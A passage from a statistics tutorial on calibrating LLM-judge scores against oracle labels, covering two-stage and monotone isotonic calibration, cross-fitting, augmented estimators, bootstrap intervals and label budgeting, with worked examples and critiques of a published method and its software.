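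In two-stage calibration, the reward never falls as the index rises, but it can fall as the judge score rises. For example, a long reply scored 0.85 may get a lower reward than a short one scored 0.80. This can also happen without a covariate such as length. Suppose a judge gives its highest scores only to flattery, and the specialists give average grades of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 to equal numbers of replies that the judge scored 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Monotone calibration pools the last two groups and gives both a reward of 0.70. In two-stage calibration, an index built from the score alone can place the 0.95 group between the other two. Isotonic regression then gives the three groups, in their original order, rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. For a policy that produced only flattery, the monotone estimate would be 0.70 and the two-stage estimate 0.60.

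### A worked example with response length

In the shop's logs, half of the replies with a particular judge score are long and half are short. The specialists' grades average 0.70 for the long ones and 0.80 for the short ones, so the judge's scores favor length more than the specialists' grades do. Monotone calibration gives all of these replies the average, 0.75.

A candidate policy writes long replies 90 percent of the time. If its long and short replies are worth the same as those in the logs, its true value at this score is

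0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.71.

The monotone estimate remains 0.75, which is 0.04 too high. The two-stage index ranks the long replies below the short ones, so isotonic regression returns 0.70 for the long replies and 0.80 for the short ones, and the average over the candidate's replies is 0.71. If the ridge penalty or a badly chosen curve had reversed this order, the last stage would have pooled the two groups and returned 0.75, the same as monotone calibration.

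With a share p of long replies in the logs, a share q under the candidate, and a gap d between the value of short and long replies at the same score, monotone calibration overstates the candidate by

(q − p) × d.

Here the error is (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.10 = 0.04. If the candidate's replies were long as often as the logged ones, the error would be zero, regardless of how much the judge's scores favor long replies. If the share of long replies rose from 50 to 60 percent, the error would be 0.01. More labels from the logging policy do not reduce the error, because 0.75 is the correct average for that policy.

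Two-stage calibration still assumes transport, meaning that a long reply from the candidate has the same value as a logged reply of the same length and score. The table varies the value of the candidate's long replies and keeps the value of its short replies at 0.80.

| Worth of the candidate's long replies | True value | Error of monotone estimate | Error of two-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
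| 0.70, as in the logs | 0.710 | +0.040 | 0 |
| 0.60, because it pads them | 0.620 | +0.130 | +0.090 |
| 0.76, because it adds useful detail | 0.764 | −0.014 | −0.054 |

In the last row, the covariate makes the estimate worse. The calibrator was fitted to logs in which long replies are worth less, so it underestimates a policy whose long replies are better than those in the logs. Two-stage calibration corrects for a change in the mix of replies, but not for a change in what each kind of reply is worth.

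### The two modes on Arena

Landesberg and Narayan ran both modes on their Arena benchmark, with response length as the only covariate. The figures are averages over all sample sizes and label fractions.

| Measure | Monotone | Two-stage with length |
|---|---|---|
| Policy pairs in the right order | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Best policy identified | 84.1% | 89.5% |
| Typical error in a policy's value | 0.022 | 0.026 |

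Each run has ten pairs, so the gain of 2.6 percentage points means one more correctly ordered pair in about every four runs. This is nearly three times the gain from calibrating on the score alone. The best policy is also correctly identified in one more run out of about every nineteen. Part of the improvement may come from using length to break ties, since two responses scored 0.85 can now receive different rewards if their lengths differ.

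Adding length made estimates of individual values slightly less accurate, raising the typical error by about as much as an additional, unrelated error of 0.013 would. With or without length, the typical error is less than a third of the 0.083 for raw judge scores, so a team that adds length gives up only a small part of the accuracy gained from calibration.

Two-stage calibration can rank policies better yet estimate each one worse if its errors are larger but more similar across policies, because shared errors cancel when policies are compared. A two-stage fit estimates more coefficients from the same labels, and errors in those coefficients affect every policy that uses the calibrator. The length relation may also have transferred imperfectly to some policies, as in the last row of the previous table. The averages do not show which cause contributed more. The unhelpful policy also counts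 only towards the rankings.

The benchmark contains six pairs of estimators that differ only in whether they use response length. Using length raised the typical error in all six. Landesberg and Narayan advise that length "improves ranking across all methods", but their table shows two exceptions. Ranking accuracy fell from 38.3 to 37.4 percent for one estimator that reweights logged responses with importance weights and from 47.1 to 46.5 percent for another. Both were already worse than guessing, so the declines matter little in practice. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points for the estimators that use fresh responses.

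All of these runs use the same five policies. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds makes the averages precise for those policies but doesn't show how well length would work with others. Length will probably help less when the candidate policies all write replies of similar length.

### Choosing a mode and its covariates

The Arena results favour two-stage calibration for ranking policies that differ in length. Monotone calibration has lower error and fewer ways to fail for checking one policy against a release threshold, provided its replies are about as long as those in the logs. The analyst can use the formula (q − p) × d to help choose between them. The change in length can be measured on all the fresh responses without new labels, and d can be estimated from the oracle slice by comparing the labels of long and short responses with similar scores.

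Monotone calibration is also preferable when the labelled slice is very small. The *CJE* documentation gives ten labelled prompts as the practical minimum for any calibration. Ten labelled replies might include five long ones, spread over several judge scores, and a two-variable curve fitted to all ten would mostly reflect noise.

Without a useful covariate, monotone calibration is the natural choice unless the labels clearly fall as scores rise over some range. Landesberg and Narayan used it for this reason on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. The oracle label was whether the code passed its tests, and GPT-4o mini estimated the probability of passing. They calibrated on GPT-4o's answers under a standard prompt, which passed 87.4 percent of the time. They then estimated the same model's pass rates under two other prompts and left out two further policies that had failed a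 transport test.

| Labels | Error of raw scores | Error after monotone calibration | Standard error of a plain average of that many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| 97 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 244 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 487 | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 974 | 0.048 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The last column is calculated from the 87.4 percent pass rate, assuming independent labels. It is close to the calibrated error at every size but the smallest. The two other prompts had pass rates of 87.2 and 87.4 percent, so reporting the logging policy's average label for both would have been nearly as accurate. The experiment confirms that monotone calibration removes the judge's bias on a task with objective labels, but it is a weak test of whether the calibrated scores can be used to distinguish between policies.

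The analyst must be able to measure a valid covariate in the same way for every response under every policy. Response length, the prompt's language and topic, and whether the response contains code all qualify. Whether the customer wrote back does not qualify in an offline evaluation, because no customer has seen the candidate policy's responses. The oracle label and anything the grader wrote while producing it do not qualify either, because unlabelled responses lack them.

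The policy's name cannot serve as a covariate for a candidate without labels of its own, because the slice has no data for estimating that name's effect. Once the candidate has labels, adding its name gives it a partly separate calibration. A covariate also has to vary enough in the logs. If the current assistant never writes more than 200 words, we cannot estimate the value of a 600-word reply from the slice.

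Including length as a covariate does not automatically penalise long replies, because the calibrator predicts the oracle label. If the specialists value fuller answers, the calibrated scores reflect that. For the same reason, a covariate cannot remove a bias that the oracle shares with the judge. On Arena the oracle is GPT-5, and if GPT-5 overrates long replies, the calibrated scores will too.

### From automatic fallback to recommended default

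In the first version of Landesberg and Narayan's paper, monotone calibration was the default and two-stage calibration was an automatic fallback. The procedure fitted both, compared their root-mean-square errors on out-of-fold predictions, and kept monotone calibration unless the two-stage error was more than one standard error lower. Statisticians often use this one-standard-error rule to favour the simpler of two models that predict about equally well.

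The rule measures how well each mode predicts single responses from the logging policy, and it can miss a bias that matters for another policy. In the length example, suppose individual labels have a standard deviation of 0.20 around the average for their length. Two-stage calibration then has an error of 0.200 per response. Monotone calibration has

√(0.20² + 0.05²) = 0.206,

because each reply lies an extra 0.05 from the shared average. With 100 labels and roughly normal errors, the standard error of such a figure is about 0.014, more than twice the difference. The rule would usually keep monotone calibration and overstate the candidate by 0.04. The slice would need more than 500 labels before a difference of 0.006 exceeded one standard error.

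In the third version, the authors recommend two-stage calibration whenever a covariate such as length is available, and monotone calibration otherwise. The title of the calibration algorithm still contains the phrase "automatic two-stage fallback" from the older design, although a line inside the algorithm makes two-stage the default. The evidence had hardly changed since the first version, which already reported 94.3 percent pairwise accuracy with length against 91.8 percent without, and recommended length for ranking. In both versions the authors assigned the modes by hand in the Arena experiment, so its results compare the two modes but do not test the selection rule.

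The software does not apply the paper's recommendation by default. Its documentation reports 92 percent pairwise accuracy on Arena with the default settings, which use no covariate, and 94 percent with a length covariate.

The documentation also tells users to refit any two-stage calibrator that they saved before version 0.8.0, using the original inputs. The notice gives no reason and refers users to the changelog. A saved calibrator may be hard to convert because it has three linked parts: the index, the reference distribution that turns index values into ranks, and the isotonic curve from ranks to rewards. If the software changed how it computes the index or the reference distribution, a new response would get a rank that the old curve does not fit. Recomputing the curve requires the original scores, covariates and labels, so teams that reuse a calibrator from one quarter to the next should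 keep them.

### Group-wise calibration

A judge's errors can depend on the length of a response and on other features that an analyst may not know in advance. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes CaLLM, a method for pairwise comparisons that calibrates a judge within many groups at once. The judge reads a prompt and two answers and gives a probability f that a person would prefer the first. Y is 1 if the person prefers the first and 0 otherwise.

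The paper defines a bias as an average error within a group. For a group g, such as the comparisons in which one answer is longer, it divides the judge's probabilities into bands and takes the largest average residual in any band:

bias(g) = max over bands of |E[Y − f | comparison in g, f in the band]|.

The documented biases correspond to groups of this kind, defined by which answer appears first, which is longer, and whether either comes from the same model family as the judge. In the length example, long and short replies are two such groups with the same score. Under monotone calibration, the average residual is −0.05 for the long replies and +0.05 for the short ones, so both groups are biased even though the overall average is zero.

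A predictor is *multicalibrated* if it is approximately calibrated in every group and band. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the concept in 2018. The classical procedure searches for a group and band where the average residual clearly differs from zero, shifts the predictions there, and repeats. Each substantial correction lowers the total squared error, so the search eventually ends. Groups may overlap, so a comparison can belong to both the longer-answer group and the same-family group.

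Since CaLLM works on text, the calibrator takes as input only a numerical representation of each comparison, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes to summarise a passage). The paper proves a bound on the bias for any group, including groups that nobody named. Apart from the tolerance of the procedure, the bound depends on products of two quantities: how much of the group's membership the representation fails to capture, and how much of the judge's error it fails to capture. Because each product is small if either quantity is small, the calibrator can correct a bias against a group that it could not identify, provided the representation captures the pattern of errors.

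If the representation misses both, calibration cannot help. Suppose a judge gives every comparison a probability of 0.5, but people prefer the first answer 60 percent of the time in half of the comparisons and 40 percent of the time in the rest. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but its bias is 0.10 in each half. If the representation does not distinguish the halves, no calibrator that uses it can do better. The paper's remedy is to add the group label as an input, which removes both products from the bound. Adding length to a two-stage index follows the same reasoning.

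The guarantee is weaker for small groups, even when the analyst names them. If f is 0.5 throughout and the tolerance is 0.02 in the paper's units, the bias is guaranteed to be at most about 0.017 for a group that makes up 36 percent of comparisons and 0.05 for one that makes up 4 percent.

Group-wise calibration would help estimate policy values when a candidate changes the mix of response types. Suppose the groups do not overlap and the average residual within each group and band is the same for the candidate as for the logging policy. The candidate's overall mean residual is then a weighted average of those residuals, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, whatever the new mix. As with the two-stage method, the assumption fails if the candidate's long replies are worth more or less than the logged ones.

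The paper reports that CaLLM reduced group-wise errors and improved predictions of human preferences on five benchmark datasets. Those experiments concern single comparisons between answers, not errors in a policy's average quality or win rate. There may also be too few labels to correct many groups separately. Three length groups and five score bands make 15 cells, so a slice of 250 labels leaves about 17 in each. If labels within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.20, the cell's average residual has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the bias in the length example. With slices of that size, a two-stage index with one or two well-chosen covariates is likely to use the labels better than a long list of groups.

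## Cross-fitting and the correction of the estimate

A calibrator matches the labels it was fitted to better than it will match new ones. In the six-reply example of the previous section, every calibrated reward lies within 0.05 of the specialists' grade. The shop should not expect that accuracy on other replies, because each grade helped to set the reward it is compared with. For example, the first reply's reward of 0.25 is the average of its own grade, 0.3, and another reply's grade, 0.2.

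The fit's error on a block of b replies understates its error on new replies by an amount we can calculate. Suppose the labels in the block vary around a common expected value with variance σ², and we fixed the block before seeing them. The squared residual then averages σ²(1 − 1/b) for the replies in the block and σ²(1 + 1/b) for a new reply. With b = 2, the average squared error is three times as large on new replies as on those in the block. With b = 1, the residual on the fitted reply is zero whatever its label.

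The average residual on the fitted labels is even less informative, because isotonic regression makes it exactly zero however poor the judge is. A correction computed from these residuals would therefore always be zero. Cross-fitting instead computes each residual with a calibrator fitted without that response's label.

### Folds and out-of-fold predictions

Landesberg and Narayan use K = 5 folds by default.

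1. Assign every prompt to one of five folds by hashing its identifier. A hash function turns a piece of text into an arbitrary-looking but reproducible number, and the remainder after division by five gives the fold.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the calibrator on the labelled responses in the other four.
3. Predict the labels in the first fold with that calibrator, and subtract each prediction from its label to get an out-of-fold residual.
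4. Repeat the two previous steps for each of the other folds.
5. Fit the calibrator once more on all the labels. This final f converts the judge scores into calibrated rewards.

In two-stage calibration, the analyst has to repeat every step in each round, including the ranking. If the reference ranks came from all the labelled responses, the indices of the held-out responses would influence the predictions for those same responses.

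Hashing the prompt identifier keeps all responses to one prompt in the same fold. This matters when several policies have labels, because a hard prompt tends to lower every policy's grade. A calibrator fitted to one policy's response therefore contains information about the grades of the others. A stable hash also gives the same folds in every run and every part of the analysis. Python's built-in hash for text changes between sessions by default, so the code needs a fixed algorithm such as SHA-256.

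Hashing doesn't guarantee folds of equal size. With ten labelled prompts, the chance that at least one of the five folds has no labels is about 48 percent. With 25, it is about 2 percent. An empty fold does no harm by itself, but a fold that holds most of the labels leaves few for fitting the calibrator used on that fold.

Three folds are enough for the six-reply example. To predict rewards for fold A, which holds the replies scored 0.2 and 0.7, we fit the calibrator to the other four replies. Their labels, in order of score, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and pooling the last two gives rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.85. The score of 0.2 is below all the fitted scores, so it gets the lowest reward, 0.2. The score of 0.7 is two thirds of the way from the fitted score of 0.5 to that of 0.8, so linear interpolation between their rewards, 0.5 and 0.85, gives 0.733.

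| Judge score | Label | Fold | Residual from the fit to all six | Out-of-fold prediction | Out-of-fold residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | A | +0.05 | 0.200 | +0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | B | −0.05 | 0.400 | −0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | C | +0.05 | 0.300 | +0.200 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | A | −0.05 | 0.733 | −0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | B | +0.05 | 0.625 | +0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | C | −0.05 | 0.900 | −0.100 |

The root-mean-square residual rises from 0.05 to 0.22. Predicting each fold with the average label of the other two would give 0.29, so the judge's scores help predict the labels, though far less than they appeared to in the original fit.

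The six out-of-fold residuals average −0.010, much closer to zero than most of the individual values, partly because the folds offset one another. If one fold has high labels, its residuals tend to be positive, but the same labels raise the calibrators' predictions for the other folds, which lowers the residuals there. The offset would be exact if the judge gave every reply the same score and the folds were equal in size.

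### The augmented estimator

The augmented estimator adds the average out-of-fold residual to the average calibrated reward:

V̂_aug = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yᵢ − f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾(Sᵢ)].

The first sum runs over all n responses, and the second runs over only the m labelled ones. The calibrator f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is fitted without the fold that contains response i. In two-stage calibration, f takes the covariates as well as S as inputs.

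Suppose the shop has twelve replies from its current assistant and chose the six labelled ones at random. The other six have scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The calibrated rewards total 3.1 for the labelled replies and 4.1 for the rest, so their average is 7.2/12 = 0.600. Adding the correction of −0.010 gives 0.590. The six labels alone average 0.517, and the estimate is higher mainly because the unlabelled replies have better scores.

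The first term benefits from the large number of scored responses, but it may be too high or too low. The second term estimates the correction needed, which is the mean residual δ from the error identity, V(π) − E[f(S)] = E[Y − f(S)]. For a calibrator fixed in advance, the expected values of the two terms are E[f(S)] and V(π) − E[f(S)], which add up to V(π), so a poor calibrator makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

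This cancellation is only approximate when the calibrator is fitted to the same labels. Landesberg and Narayan use the final f in the first term, because fitting on all the labels gives it lower variance. In the second term they use five other calibrators, each fitted on about four fifths of the labels. The errors of f and of those five should be similar but not identical. They could instead average the five calibrators' predictions in the first term, so that each calibrator's error enters both terms with opposite signs.

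### Derivation from the influence function

Landesberg and Narayan derive the estimator by treating unlabelled responses as data with missing labels. Z is the calibrator's input, either the judge score alone or the index built from the score and covariates. L is 1 if a response has a label and 0 otherwise, e(Z) is the probability that a response with that Z is labelled, and μ(Z) = E[Y | Z] is the true average label given Z. θ is the mean we want to estimate.

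An influence function measures how far an estimate moves, in large samples, when we add one more observation. The *efficient* influence function is the influence function of the estimator with the smallest large-sample variance that the assumptions allow. We can build it here in three steps.

1. If every response had a label, the estimate would be the average label, and a response would contribute Y − θ.
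2. Split that contribution into μ(Z) − θ, which we can compute for every response once we know μ, and Y − μ(Z), which we can compute only for labelled ones.
3. Multiply the second part by L/e(Z). A response with a one-in-twenty chance of selection then counts twenty times if selected and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

The result is

φ = μ(Z) − θ + [L / e(Z)] · [Y − μ(Z)].

Multiplying the whole label by L/e(Z) would also give an unbiased estimate, but it would magnify all the variation in the labels. The efficient form magnifies only the part of the label that Z does not predict, so a more informative judge gives a more precise estimate.

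Setting the average of φ to zero and replacing μ by cross-fitted predictions f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in the residual, and by f elsewhere, gives the general estimator:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ { f(Zᵢ) + [Lᵢ / e(Zᵢ)] · [Yᵢ − f⁽⁻ⁱ⁾(Zᵢ)] }.

If every response has the same chance of selection, e is about m/n. The weight on a labelled residual is then n/m, and dividing by n leaves 1/m, as in the simpler formula.

The general form matters when the shop deliberately labels some responses more often than others. Suppose it has 2,000 replies, of which 400 scored below 0.5. It labels a quarter of the low-scoring replies and a sixteenth of the rest, which gives 100 labels in each group. The calibrator comes from last quarter's labels, so all the new residuals are already out-of-sample. They average −0.10 in the low group and +0.02 in the high group. A plain average over the 200 labels would give a correction of −0.04. The low group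 makes up only a fifth of the replies, however, so the right correction is

(100 × 4 × −0.10 + 100 × 16 × 0.02) / 2,000 = −0.004.

The plain average would move the estimate ten times as far as it should. The main analysis function in the *CJE* software accepts known unequal rates. A simpler function that estimates the mean of one sample does not use weights and requires an equal-probability slice.

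### Earlier work and isotonic calibration of cross-fitted estimates

Statisticians used the weighted-residual formula for missing data long before anyone applied it to language models. In 2018 Victor Chernozhukov and six colleagues combined estimating equations of this kind with cross-fitting and called the method *double machine learning*. Their equations are insensitive to small errors in the fitted functions, and cross-fitting predicts each outcome with a model that was not trained on it. This combination lets researchers use flexible prediction methods and still compute valid confidence intervals for an average effect.

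Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, studied the case of a small labelled sample, a large unlabelled one and no ready-made predictor. They train a predictor on each set of K − 1 folds, average the predictors' outputs over the unlabelled data, and correct the result with the out-of-fold residuals. In their simulations, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than prediction-powered inference, which has to reserve some labels for training. When the features carried no information about the outcome, the classical method, which uses only the labelled data, did better than both. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the labels would likewise not help.

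Van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024), in *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, apply isotonic regression after cross-fitting. *Cross-Calibration*, a guide to van der Laan's software, describes the same order. The analyst cross-fits a flexible model and pools its out-of-fold predictions, then fits one calibration map to the pooled predictions, without a separate holdout sample. Because the analyst fits that map to all the outcomes, the residuals again average zero with isotonic regression.

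This zero is useful in their method. They prove that isotonic calibration makes the cross-fitted estimates satisfy the conditions under which the leading bias terms vanish. The zero also means that a residual correction would not change the estimate. Reusing the labels is less risky at this stage because the isotonic map can stretch or flatten the gaps between predictions but cannot reverse their order, and each prediction was made without using that response's own outcome. Increasing functions also have limited freedom to fit noise.

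Their method helps most in causal studies, where the analyst has to estimate both an outcome model and the weights that account for who received the treatment. According to *Causal Inference*, another of the software guides, confidence intervals from standard methods often require good estimates of both, and calibration keeps them valid under weaker conditions. In judge evaluation, the labelling probability corresponds to the treatment probability. The shop knows this probability because it drew the sample, so that part of the benefit is smaller here.

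The same reasoning suggests that the residual correction should change little in monotone calibration. Since the rewards and labels have the same mean on the slice, the uncorrected estimate equals

mean label on the slice + (mean reward over all responses − mean reward on the slice).

In the twelve-reply example, this is 0.517 + (0.600 − 0.517) = 0.600. The uncorrected estimate already adjusts the mean label for the better scores of the unlabelled replies. The remaining bias comes from using the same labels to fit f and to set its average, and it should shrink quickly as the slice grows.

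Landesberg and Narayan attribute part of their method's success on Arena to removing this bias. In their diagnostics, they divide the error of each estimate by its estimated standard error, over 600 runs at each label fraction. With 5 percent of responses labelled, these standardised errors averaged +0.48 with a standard deviation of 3.11 for the uncorrected estimates, and +0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.98 for the augmented ones. Because the standard errors differ between the methods, dividing each average by its own standard deviation gives a fairer comparison.

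| Share of responses labelled | Uncorrected | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| 10% | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| 25% | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| 50% | −0.03 | +0.12 |

The correction hardly moved the centre of the errors, but their standard deviation fell from about 3 to about 1 with 5 percent of responses labelled. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from more realistic standard errors, although this comparison is rough because each row combines sample sizes and policies. The correction may matter more for flexible first stages that use many covariates, because they can overfit more easily.

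### Conditions on the labels

The derivation requires the shop to choose responses for labelling with known probabilities that depend only on recorded features, not on what the label would be. A random draw meets this condition, but it can fail later if some of the drawn responses go ungraded. Suppose the shop draws 100 replies and the specialists grade 80, skipping the 20 most complicated conversations. If the residuals average zero on the graded replies and would have averaged −0.15 on the skipped ones, the correction should be −0.03, but the shop computes zero. Every kind of response must also have some chance of being selected. If the shop never labels replies in Spanish, reweighting the labelled replies cannot make them represent the Spanish ones.

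The judge and its grading instructions have to stay the same. Labeling a random slice drawn over the whole period gives some protection, because its residuals include scores from before and after any change, in roughly the same proportions as the full data. If all the labels predate an update to the judge, the correction reflects only the old judge's errors.

The prompts also need to be independent draws from the population of interest. The *CJE* software treats responses with the same prompt identifier as one cluster when it computes uncertainty, but the shop sometimes needs a broader grouping. If 2,000 messages come from 300 customers, messages from the same customer resemble each other. If they are split across folds, the calibrator is fitted to near-copies of the held-out responses it has to predict. Keeping each customer's messages in one fold prevents this.

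The software cannot verify from the scores and labels that the draw was random or that the judge stayed stable, so the shop has to keep records of both.

### Labels from the logging policy and from the candidate

The augmented estimator corrects the mean of the policy whose responses carry the labels. If the shop labels a random sample of the candidate's own replies, their average residual estimates δ(π′), and adding it corrects the candidate's level even if the calibrator transports badly. If the residuals come from the logging policy, they estimate δ(π0) instead. The expected estimate for the candidate is then

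E[f(S) under π′] + δ(π0) = V(π′) − δ(π′) + δ(π0).

Since the calibrator was fitted to π0, δ(π0) is close to zero, and almost the whole error −δ(π′) remains.

The four replies from the previous section's candidate scored 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and their calibrated rewards average 0.70. But the specialists would have graded them 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, an average of 0.55.

| Residuals added to the candidate's mean reward | Correction | Estimate | Error |
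|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.700 | +0.150 |
| the six logged replies | −0.010 | 0.690 | +0.140 |
| the candidate's two replies scored 0.8 | −0.200 | 0.500 | −0.050 |
| all four of the candidate's replies | −0.150 | 0.550 | 0 |

The candidate's labels were not used to fit the calibrator, so their residuals are out-of-sample without folds. If the shop pools labels from both policies to fit one calibrator, it needs cross-fitting again.

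Landesberg and Narayan do not specify whose labels to use in the residual term. In their general set-up, the oracle slice comes from the logging policy. Their bootstrap algorithm fits one calibrator and then computes the augmented estimate "for each policy". If it uses the logging policy's residuals every time, it adds the same small constant to each estimate. That constant cancels when policies are compared, so it does not correct any candidate's transport error. Their efficiency result is stated for a policy with labels on a random sample of its own responses, so it does not support adding another policy's residuals.

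They discuss adding a candidate policy's own average residual to its estimate as an "intercept correction" after a failed transport test. They advise against relying on this by default because it corrects only the mean, and prefer to recalibrate for that policy or leave its level unreported. If only the mean is needed and the candidate's labels are a random sample, the correction is sound, though imprecise if the sample is small.

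The *CJE* software has become more explicit about unlabelled candidates. The documentation for release 0.2.25 described learning the mapping from labelled samples and applying it "everywhere", with no caution beside it. The current documentation marks a policy without labels as having "borrowed calibration" and reports its transport as not checked. Such a policy also gets no decision-ready verdict, even if the confidence interval for the difference between the two policies excludes zero.

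In the documentation's synthetic example, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.696 to 0.876 for the production policy, which has ten labels, and from 0.766 to 0.882 for the candidate, which has none. The candidate's interval is narrower because the calculation accounts for the sampling of prompts and the error in fitting the calibrator, but not the possibility that the calibrator is wrong for the candidate's responses. The documentation recommends labelling at least 20 random responses from each policy compared.

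## Confidence intervals and the number of labels

The shop's estimate of a policy's value would change if it drew different prompts, and would change again if the specialists happened to grade different replies. A confidence interval has to allow for both. Landesberg and Narayan therefore write the variance of the estimate as a sum:

Var_total = Var_eval + Var_cal.

Var_eval comes from sampling the prompts, with the calibrator held fixed. Var_cal comes from fitting the calibrator to a limited number of labels.

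For a policy with its own random slice of labels, the influence function from the previous section gives the approximate size of each part. Let σ² be the variance of the labels and R² the share of it that the calibrator explains. Then

Var_total ≈ R²σ²/n + (1 − R²)σ²/m,

where n is the number of scored responses and m the number of labelled ones. Judge scores reveal the explained part of the variation for every response, but only the labels carry information about the rest.

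Suppose the specialists' grades have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the calibrator explains a fifth of their variance. With 2,000 scored replies and 100 labels, the prompts contribute a standard error of 0.002 and the calibrator contributes 0.018. Scoring another 2,000 replies would leave the total standard error at about 0.018, while grading another 100 would cut it to 0.013. An analyst who ignored the calibrator's error would report an interval of ±0.004 instead of ±0.035.

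### Jackknife and bootstrap

A jackknife measures how much an estimate moves when the analyst leaves out part of the data. In the version that Landesberg and Narayan use, the analyst leaves out one fold of labels at a time, refits the calibrator on the others, and recomputes the policy's value. With K folds this gives K estimates V̂⁽⁻ᵏ⁾, whose mean is V̄, and

Var_cal = [(K − 1)/K] Σ (V̂⁽⁻ᵏ⁾ − V̄)².

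If the shop's five estimates are 0.612, 0.598, 0.605, 0.621 and 0.594, their mean is 0.606 and their squared deviations add up to 0.00047. Multiplying this sum by 4/5 gives a variance of 0.000376, or a standard error of 0.019. The formula multiplies the sum by 4/5, rather than dividing it by 5 to get an average, because any two of the estimates share three quarters of their labels and so lie close together. For a plain average of labels in equal folds, the formula gives the usual variance estimate for the mean of K fold averages.

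The analyst then adds Var_eval and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. That multiplier is too small for a variance estimated from five numbers. If the errors are normal and nearly all of the variance comes from the calibrator, the interval covers the true value 88 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent would require a multiplier of 2.78. Isotonic regression can also make the fit change abruptly, because pooled blocks can split or merge when a few labels drop out. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that this complicates any formal guarantee for the jackknife.

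They recommend a bootstrap instead, which imitates repeating the whole study.

1. Draw as many prompts as the study has, with replacement, and keep every policy's response to each drawn prompt. Some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the calibrator on the labels in this resample.
3. Compute the augmented estimate (the mean calibrated reward plus the mean out-of-fold residual) for each policy.
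4. Repeat 2,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

Resampling whole prompts changes both the evaluation set and the oracle slice, so it captures the variance from both. Copies of a prompt have to stay in the same fold.

The published algorithm also redraws any resample with fewer than 30 labels. The smallest test had 250 prompts, 5 percent of them labelled, so if only one policy had labels, a resample would hold about 12 and almost never reach 30. That test must therefore have used a lower minimum or counted labels from several policies. If the original sample has around 30 labels, the rule would discard the resamples with the fewest labels. Those tend to give the most variable estimates, so the interval would be somewhat too narrow.

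### Interval coverage on Arena

Nominal 95 percent intervals around the raw judge means contained the true value in none of the 50 runs on the Arena benchmark. They missed mainly because the raw means are typically off by 0.083, not because of sampling variance. Scoring more responses narrows the intervals but doesn't correct this error.

With calibrated rewards, coverage depends on how the analyst computes the standard error. Each row below combines 600 runs across four sample sizes, 50 random seeds and three policies.

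| Share of responses labelled | Calibrator treated as fixed | Jackknife | Bootstrap with augmented estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 42% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 56% | 87% | 97% |

Landesberg and Narayan also report coverage separately for eight combinations of sample size and label fraction (5 or 25 percent). Coverage ranged from 15 to 52 percent with the calibrator treated as fixed, from 70 to 89 percent with the jackknife, and from 93 to 99 percent with the bootstrap. They summarise the bootstrap results as about 95 percent, but several settings are a little higher, which means the intervals are slightly wide.

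The main results table in the same paper gives 85.0 percent for monotone calibration and 86.1 percent for two-stage calibration with length. These figures are probably lower than the 95 percent because they come from jackknife intervals. They match the jackknife column above if we allow for the main table's extra runs with every response labelled. A second table, which isolates the effect of each component, lists the bootstrap as its method and gives 95 percent.

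The *CJE* documentation has since replaced the lower figures with results from a corrected rerun over the same 25 settings, with 50 seeds each. Coverage was 93.9 percent for monotone calibration and 95.6 percent with the length covariate. The rerun used the software's current default, an analytic interval whose standard error comes from a formula that groups responses by prompt and includes the error from fitting the calibrator. The paper recommends always using the bootstrap, but in the current software users have to request it.

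In an independent study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to compare interval methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals at that size. The Arena tests of the bootstrap began at 250 prompts, so they are not evidence against his warning. His software, evalstats, reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. *CJE* will calibrate with as few as four labelled prompts, below its own practical minimum of ten.

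These coverage figures all exclude the unhelpful policy, whose value the calibrator overstates by 0.31. With 50 labels like those in Sood's Arena sample, an interval would extend only about 0.06 on each side, so one based on the reused calibrator would miss the true value every time. Coverage of 95 percent therefore holds for policies on which the calibrator's average error is close to zero, and the width of an interval does not show whether a new policy is one of them.

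### Dividing a budget between labels and scores

Suppose a judge score costs c_S and an oracle label c_Y. With a total budget B, the shop wants the smallest possible variance:

minimise σ²_eval/n + σ²_cal/m, subject to c_S n + c_Y m = B.

Here σ²_eval and σ²_cal are the two variances before dividing by the sample sizes. At the best allocation, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether the shop spends it on scores or on labels. Spending a dollar on scores reduces the variance by σ²_eval/(c_S n²), and spending it on labels by σ²_cal/(c_Y m²). Setting the two equal gives

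m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) × √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval).

Because of the square roots, a label that is 100 times as expensive should make the labelled share only ten times smaller.

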